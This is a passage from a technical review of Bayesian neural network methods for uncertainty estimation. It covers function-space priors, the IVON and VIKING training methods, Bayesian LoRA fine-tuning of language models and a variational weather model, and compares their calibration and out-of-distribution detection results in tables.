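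*Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the GP prior and changes the divergence. It evaluates the network's distribution and the prior at M measurement points and adds γM to the variance of every output, with γ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰. With three points, a linear combination of outputs that has no variance under the network and a variance of 1 under the GP then adds about 10.5 to the divergence instead of infinity. The paper approximates the network as linear in its weights, which makes the network's distribution over functions Gaussian, so the rest of the calculation is matrix algebra.

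The measurement points determine where the prior applies. For tabular data, Cinquin and Bamler drew them evenly from a bounded region meant to contain every input of interest. They then tested whether the model's uncertainty could separate familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The table shows the accuracy in percent on five of their eleven data sets, where guessing would give 50. FVI, an earlier method with a Gaussian process (GP) prior, adds random noise to keep the divergence finite.

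| Data set | Cinquin and Bamler | FVI | Function prior from weights | Mean-field | Sparse GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89.3 | 59.4 | 70.5 | 56.3 | 94.7 |
| Naval | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Protein | 86.0 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 69.3 | 96.7 |
| Wave | 97.5 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |
| Denmark | 52.1 | 61.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 |

The new method had the best average rank among the Bayesian networks, and ordinary mean-field inference was usually well behind. All the networks used independent Gaussians on the weights, so a richer family of distributions can't explain the differences. On the Denmark data, however, the new method was barely better than guessing.

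In image experiments, detection accuracy depended heavily on the choice of measurement points. For a network trained on MNIST, accuracy was 92.1% with points made of random pixels, no better than the 92.8% from mean-field inference. It rose to 98.0% when the points were images of handwritten Japanese characters. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, the same change raised accuracy from 85.3% to 99.7%. D'Angelo and Henning had already objected that such methods require someone to specify in advance where the prior should hold, which is close to training on OOD examples.

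If a good prior over functions is available, the network may not be needed. Cinquin and Bamler modelled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 measurements by drifting buoys, using a GP prior that reflects the physics of fluids. Their network had a test log-likelihood of −6.6, against −22.7 for the method that derives its function prior from a prior over weights. The GP on its own did better still, at −0.5. However, GPs are impractical for large data sets, where a network with a GP prior is more useful.

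### Adding uncertainty that grows with distance

The infinite-feature extension of Kristiadi and colleagues adds a GP to a trained network, with variance that grows with the cube of the distance from zero. The practical version places ReLU units in both directions from zero along every input variable and averages their variances. An unusual value in a single variable is therefore enough to add uncertainty, whereas a product of the variances would be zero whenever any variable was zero.

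The method doesn't fit the added GP to the data, because the GP's posterior is approximately its prior. Kristiadi and colleagues assume that the training inputs lie close to the origin, which one can arrange by centring and scaling them. The GP's variance is negligible there, so the measurements would hardly change it.

In a classifier, this growth makes every class equally probable in the limit, but confidence can fall slowly. Suppose a variance of 0.01x³ is added to the earlier classifier, which has a mean slope of 2 and a slope variance of 1. The confidence stays at 0.70 at x = 1, and is 0.95 at x = 10, 0.90 at x = 100 and 0.72 at x = 1,000. To improve uncertainty at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the GP to the network's internal representations of the input.

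The extension assumes that unfamiliar inputs are far from the origin, so it can't help in a gap that contains the origin. If the data lie between −1 and −0.5 and between 0.5 and 1, the added variance at 0 is exactly zero.

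## Tests on images, text and other large problems

Researchers test image and text networks on unfamiliar inputs in two ways. One is to corrupt familiar images, for example by blurring them. The correct labels stay the same, so researchers can still compare the network's confidence with its accuracy. The other is to give the network inputs that belong to none of its classes and check only whether it is less certain than on familiar inputs.

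### A benchmark from 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran both kinds of test on several methods. They trained a small network on MNIST, then tested it on digits rotated or shifted by increasing amounts and on pictures of letters. The mean-field variational network had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) on strongly altered ones. It was also less certain about the letters, where most of the methods were confidently wrong.

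The CIFAR-10 tests used 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths, which gave 80 versions of the test set. The table shows the median over these versions and the upper quartile, which describes the harder ones. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
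| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| Variational | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.604 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.732 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.633 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.572 |

The variational network halved the median calibration error, and its advantage in Brier score grew with the corruption, although it had none at the lower quartile (0.250 against 0.243 for the ordinary network). But temperature scaling, which does not account for model uncertainty, reduced the calibration error slightly more, and the ensemble did better than the variational network on every measure in the table.

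The variational network also had a different design from the network it was compared with. To make variational training work, Ovadia and colleagues gave random weights to only one layer in each block, removed batch normalisation (a step that rescales the activity inside the network) and changed the type of unit. Some of the difference in results could come from those changes.

Variational training did worse on larger problems. On ImageNet, a network with only its last layer variational had a median calibration error of 0.106, against 0.102 for the ordinary network. In a classifier of newsgroup posts, a variational last layer gave more confident wrong answers than an ordinary one, especially on sentences from an unrelated collection.

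Full variational training failed completely on 37 million records of online advertisements. Its Brier score was 0.512 and its calibration error was 0.254 at all three quartiles of corruption. People clicked on about a quarter of the advertisements, so a model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same.

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that variational inference was promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but hard to get working on larger data sets. They also found that the ranking of methods on MNIST did not hold on the other data sets, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions from small tests.

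### Getting the variances from the optimiser

Part of the difficulty was training itself. Bayes by Backprop needs gradients for twice as many numbers, and random weights make those gradients noisy. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, present an optimiser called IVON that trains the same kind of mean-field Gaussian at close to the cost of Adam, a standard optimiser. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient and uses it to scale the steps. IVON keeps a running average h of the curvature instead, and gets the weight's standard deviation from it. One step goes as follows:

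1. Draw each weight as w = μ + τε, with ε from a standard Gaussian.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss at w, as in ordinary training.
3. Estimate the curvature as g × (w − μ)/τ², and mix a little of this estimate into h, with a small correction that keeps h positive.
4. Move μ against a running average of the gradient plus weight decay, dividing the step by h + δ, where δ is the strength of weight decay.
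5. Set τ = 1/√(N(h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples.

The last line is the formula 1/τ² = 1/s² + c from the section on variational training, with c = Nh and 1/s² = Nδ.

The third step works because its estimates average to the true curvature. For example, if the weight from that section, with μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.127, fits best at 0.5 and the curvature is 2, a draw of ε = 1.5 gives a gradient of 0.381 and a curvature estimate of 4.5, while ε = −0.8 gives an estimate of 1.28. Each estimate equals 2ε², and ε² averages 1, so the estimates average 2. The calculation needs only the gradient that training already computes.

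The running average h changes very slowly, however, which affects weights that the data leave undetermined. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Shen and colleagues, N is 50,000 and δ is 0.0002, so the prior standard deviation is 0.316, and τ should end up at that value for an undetermined weight. But h starts at 0.5, and each of the 200,000 training steps replaces only a hundred-thousandth of it. About 13.5% of the starting value remains at the end, which keeps τ at 0.017, about 18 times too small. The spread that should produce disagreement on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends partly on the starting value of h. Lowering it would allow more spread but worsens performance on familiar data. With a start of 0.01, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 86.7% and the calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.102.

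The next table compares methods on a network with 20 layers and 272,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the percentage of times a random image from another data set scored as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 50%. SGD is ordinary training by gradient descent. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through near the end of training.

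| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | House numbers (SVHN) | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9 | 0.040 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | 0.053 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9 | 0.008 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| SWAG | 92.5 | 0.024 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| IVON | 92.7 | 0.008 | 89.2 | 89.0 |

Compared with SGD, IVON reduced the calibration error on familiar images by four fifths. It reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs on unfamiliar images by only about a fifth, from 13.3% to 10.8% for house numbers and from 13.7% to 11.0% for flowers. A single run at the mean weights was already 92.5% accurate but had a calibration error of 0.034, so the higher accuracy comes mostly from the training and the better calibration mostly from averaging over draws.

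IVON did best on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but SWAG clearly did better than IVON on severely corrupted ones, where IVON still beat SGD. On familiar images, an ensemble of five SGD networks reached 93.6% accuracy, higher than a single IVON network, but its calibration error was also slightly higher, at 0.014.

The gains on familiar data extend to much larger networks, with some exceptions. On ImageNet, a network with 26 million weights was 77.5% accurate with a calibration error of 0.022 when trained with IVON, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 with SGD. For the 20-layer network on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, averaging over IVON's draws raised the calibration error from 0.020, the same as SGD's, to 0.060. If the averaged predictions were too cautious, this would fit the finding of Odgers and colleagues that mean-field inference is too uncertain among the training data.

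IVON was also used to train GPT-2-type language models from scratch. The one with 773 million weights reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a version of Adam. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The test text was held out from the same source as the training text, so these scores don't measure the models' uncertainty about unfamiliar text.

Better scores don't necessarily mean a better approximation to the posterior. A 2021 competition tested the approximation by comparing each method's predictions with those of HMC. The winner, a mixture of five networks trained with an earlier version of IVON, predicted the same class as HMC on 78.7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The runner-up, a mixture built with SWAG, agreed on 77.8%, and a variant of ensembles agreed on 77.3%. On images, the three methods were about equally far from HMC.

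### Letting the weights vary together

IVON still treats the weights as independent. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It starts from the fact that many settings of the weights describe the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In a large network, small steps in many directions in weight space leave the loss at every training example unchanged. VIKING gives all of these directions one standard deviation, σ_ker, and all the other directions a second one, σ_im.

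VIKING solves the problem of the paired hidden units from the section on variational training, where the data constrained only the sum of two output weights. With σ_ker = 1 and σ_im = 0.022, it matches the exact posterior and gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.032 in the best mean-field fit.

To sample a set of weights, VIKING draws a random vector and splits it into two parts, which it scales separately. The first part is the nearest vector that leaves the training losses unchanged, and the second is the remainder, which lies in directions that change those losses. For a network with D weights, the matrix that performs this projection has D² entries, too many to store, so VIKING uses an iterative solver and works on small batches of data.

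Two numbers describe a posterior only crudely, and the data determine σ_ker only indirectly. Fadel and colleagues set the prior's standard deviation equal to σ_ker and learn both together. Minimizing the complexity term alone would make σ_ker² exceed σ_im² by the sum of the squared mean weights divided by the number of constrained directions. The spread away from the data then depends on how large the trained weights are, and there are no measurements there to check it against.

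The OOD detection test ranked images by how much the predictions of different draws disagreed. The table gives the same ranking measure as above, in percent.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | MAP | IVON | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 92.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 93.4 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| Digits | Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
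| Clothing | Digits | 72.8 | 80.1 | 89.8 |
| Clothing | Japanese characters | 79.1 | 86.7 | 92.6 |
| Clothing | Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 65.9 | 73.9 | 83.0 |

The gains over the MAP network are large for the clothing classifier, and VIKING beats IVON on five of the six pairs. The comparison with MAP is not entirely direct, because Fadel and colleagues took the MAP results from an earlier paper, and a single network can't use disagreement as its score.

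VIKING also did better than MAP on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.7% against 82.4%, and its negative log-likelihood was 0.41 against 0.54. These gains may partly reflect weak baselines. Shen and colleagues reached 91.9% with SGD and 92.7% with IVON on a network of the same size, whereas IVON reached only 83.5% in the VIKING paper. Some of the paper's calibration errors are also hard to interpret. The MAP network was 98.6% accurate on digits, with average confidence of 99.6%, so its calibration error can't exceed about 0.02 by the usual definition, but the reported value is 0.247.

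The evidence conflicts on whether IVON's uncertainty grows in gaps between data. A plot by Shen and colleagues shows it growing between clusters. Fadel and colleagues ran a one-dimensional test with ten points on a sine curve, split into two groups. IVON's draws fitted the curve but gave little useful information about uncertainty, while VIKING's band widened near the edge of the data and beyond it. The starting value of h may explain part of IVON's failure in this test. Fadel and colleagues set it to 15, which limits every weight's initial standard deviation to 0.08. If h changed as slowly as Shen and colleagues recommend, it would have fallen by only about 5% over 5,000 steps.

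### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on examples of a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train by keeping each original weight matrix fixed and adding a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This makes it feasible to put a distribution over the correction weights, even in a model with billions of weights.

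Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model badly overconfident even on data similar to its training data. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 family by maximum likelihood and tested them on held-out questions from the same data sets.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative log-likelihood before | Negative log-likelihood after |
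|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two words (Winogrande) | 51% | 76% | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| Questions about medical images (SLAKE) | 79% | 89% | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVerse) | 50% | 51% | 1.75 | 4.76 |
| Matching a curve to its formula (SRQA) | 67% | 97% | 1.92 | 0.09 |

On Winogrande, the model got many more questions right after fine-tuning, but its likelihood became worse. Assigning each word a probability of one half would give a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 per question. On the curve-matching task, which has far more training data, fine-tuning improved both accuracy and likelihood.

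Several methods replace the single correction with a distribution. BLoB applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A, with an independent Gaussian on each weight, and ScalaBL uses fewer extra parameters by working in a space with as many dimensions as the rank. Samplawski and colleagues tested these and other methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On the familiar questions that most earlier papers used, temperature scaling was often competitive with the recent Bayesian methods. As the Winogrande training set grew, all the methods came to perform similarly. Samplawski and colleagues argue that many of the usual tasks leave little for fine-tuning to improve, so Bayesian fine-tuning becomes mainly a computationally intensive way to calibrate a model on familiar data. The usual tests are therefore a poor guide to whether a distribution over weights helps on unfamiliar data.

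Uncertainty should also widen less automatically than in the regression examples, where distance multiplied small differences in slope. Qwen3 and LLaMA models rescale their internal features to a standard length before the layers that carry these corrections, so an unfamiliar question doesn't give those layers larger inputs. If every weight in A had the same spread, the variance of its output would be about the same for every input. A layer's correction can become more uncertain only if an unfamiliar input's features point in directions where the fine-tuning data left the weights less determined.

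In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) keep the LoRA corrections fixed after training and put a distribution only on the last layer. That layer therefore has to receive different features for different inputs. They point out that ordinary LoRA often uses little more than one of its available directions, which can make different inputs look alike. Their version prevents this by requiring the directions to be at right angles to one another.

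Xiang and colleagues tested their method on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B with six common-sense reasoning benchmarks, and found it more accurate and better calibrated than existing methods on both familiar and shifted questions. The method combines new corrections, a variational last layer and a Laplace approximation that refines the last layer's covariance. Any advantage over ordinary LoRA therefore isn't due to variational training alone, although they say calibration was already strong without the Laplace step.

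*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing calibration error by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion weights, while accuracy stayed competitive on familiar and OOD data. The 84% is the best case, not an average, and it doesn't show how much of the gain appears on unfamiliar questions.

In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) treat a correction of rank r as a sum of r simple pieces and switch pieces off at random during both training and prediction. They report excellent calibration without a loss of accuracy. As with Monte Carlo dropout, though, the different corrections this produces are only versions of one trained correction with pieces missing.

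### A weather model with uncertain weights

In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) converted an ordinary forecasting network into a variational one called Pangu-Bayes. They first trained the ordinary network for 60,000 steps to predict the weather six hours ahead. They then replaced every weight with an independent Gaussian centred on its trained value, used a prior centred on the same values, and trained for another 30,000 steps with the complexity term of the loss multiplied by 0.0001.

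The final 14,000 training steps trained the weight distributions together with a second network that perturbs the current state of the atmosphere. The loss in this stage compares a set of forecasts with the outcome and penalises both too little and too much spread. The final uncertainty therefore depends on measured forecast errors as well as the prior, unlike the spread from the ELBO alone.

Forecasts of tropical cyclones are the closest the study comes to a test on unusual conditions. On 90 cyclones from 2023 that were not in its training data, Pangu-Bayes had track errors that were on average 54% lower than those of the competing systems. Those systems differ from Pangu-Bayes in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much the weight distribution contributed. The improvements in predicted wind and pressure came mainly from a separate module.

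Hu and colleagues made a more informative comparison within the model, between forecasts that differed only in the model's weights and forecasts that differed only in the state of the atmosphere. In cases chosen because each source of variation had an advantage on one task, varying the weights generally gave the wider spread, but varying the atmosphere was more useful for tracks, with errors about 27% lower. Neither set of forecasts captured all of the strongest early intensification in the two typhoons they examined closely, and in global forecasts the spread of some wind variables was too small.

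The test cyclones were not in the training data, but they were similar to those that were. Hu and colleagues state that their weight distribution doesn't capture uncertainty from a shift in the data, and that tests under such a shift are still needed.

### The cost of training and prediction

A mean-field network stores two numbers per weight, compared with ten for an ensemble of ten networks. Most of the extra computation comes at prediction time, because each draw of the weights usually requires another run of the network.

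| Method | Training, compared with one ordinary network | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 10 times the computation | 10 |
| IVON | the same time for the 20-layer classifier, 19% to 23% more for GPT-2 | 64 in the image tests |
| VIKING | about ten backward passes per step instead of one | 20 |
| Pangu-Bayes | 44,000 further steps after 60,000 ordinary ones | 48 (8 draws of the weights, 6 perturbations each) |

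On CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 draws but found diminishing returns beyond about five, for both variational networks and ensembles, so fewer draws may be enough. But for GPT-2, averaging over IVON's draws improved perplexity only with more than eight.

For language models, the computation required can determine which method is practical. The method of Lin and colleagues took only about 1.2 times as much computation to train as ordinary LoRA. Samplawski and colleagues used ten draws per prediction, each requiring a full run of the model, whereas temperature scaling needs one run. The variational last layer of Xiang and colleagues also needs only one full run, because it repeats just the last layer for each draw.
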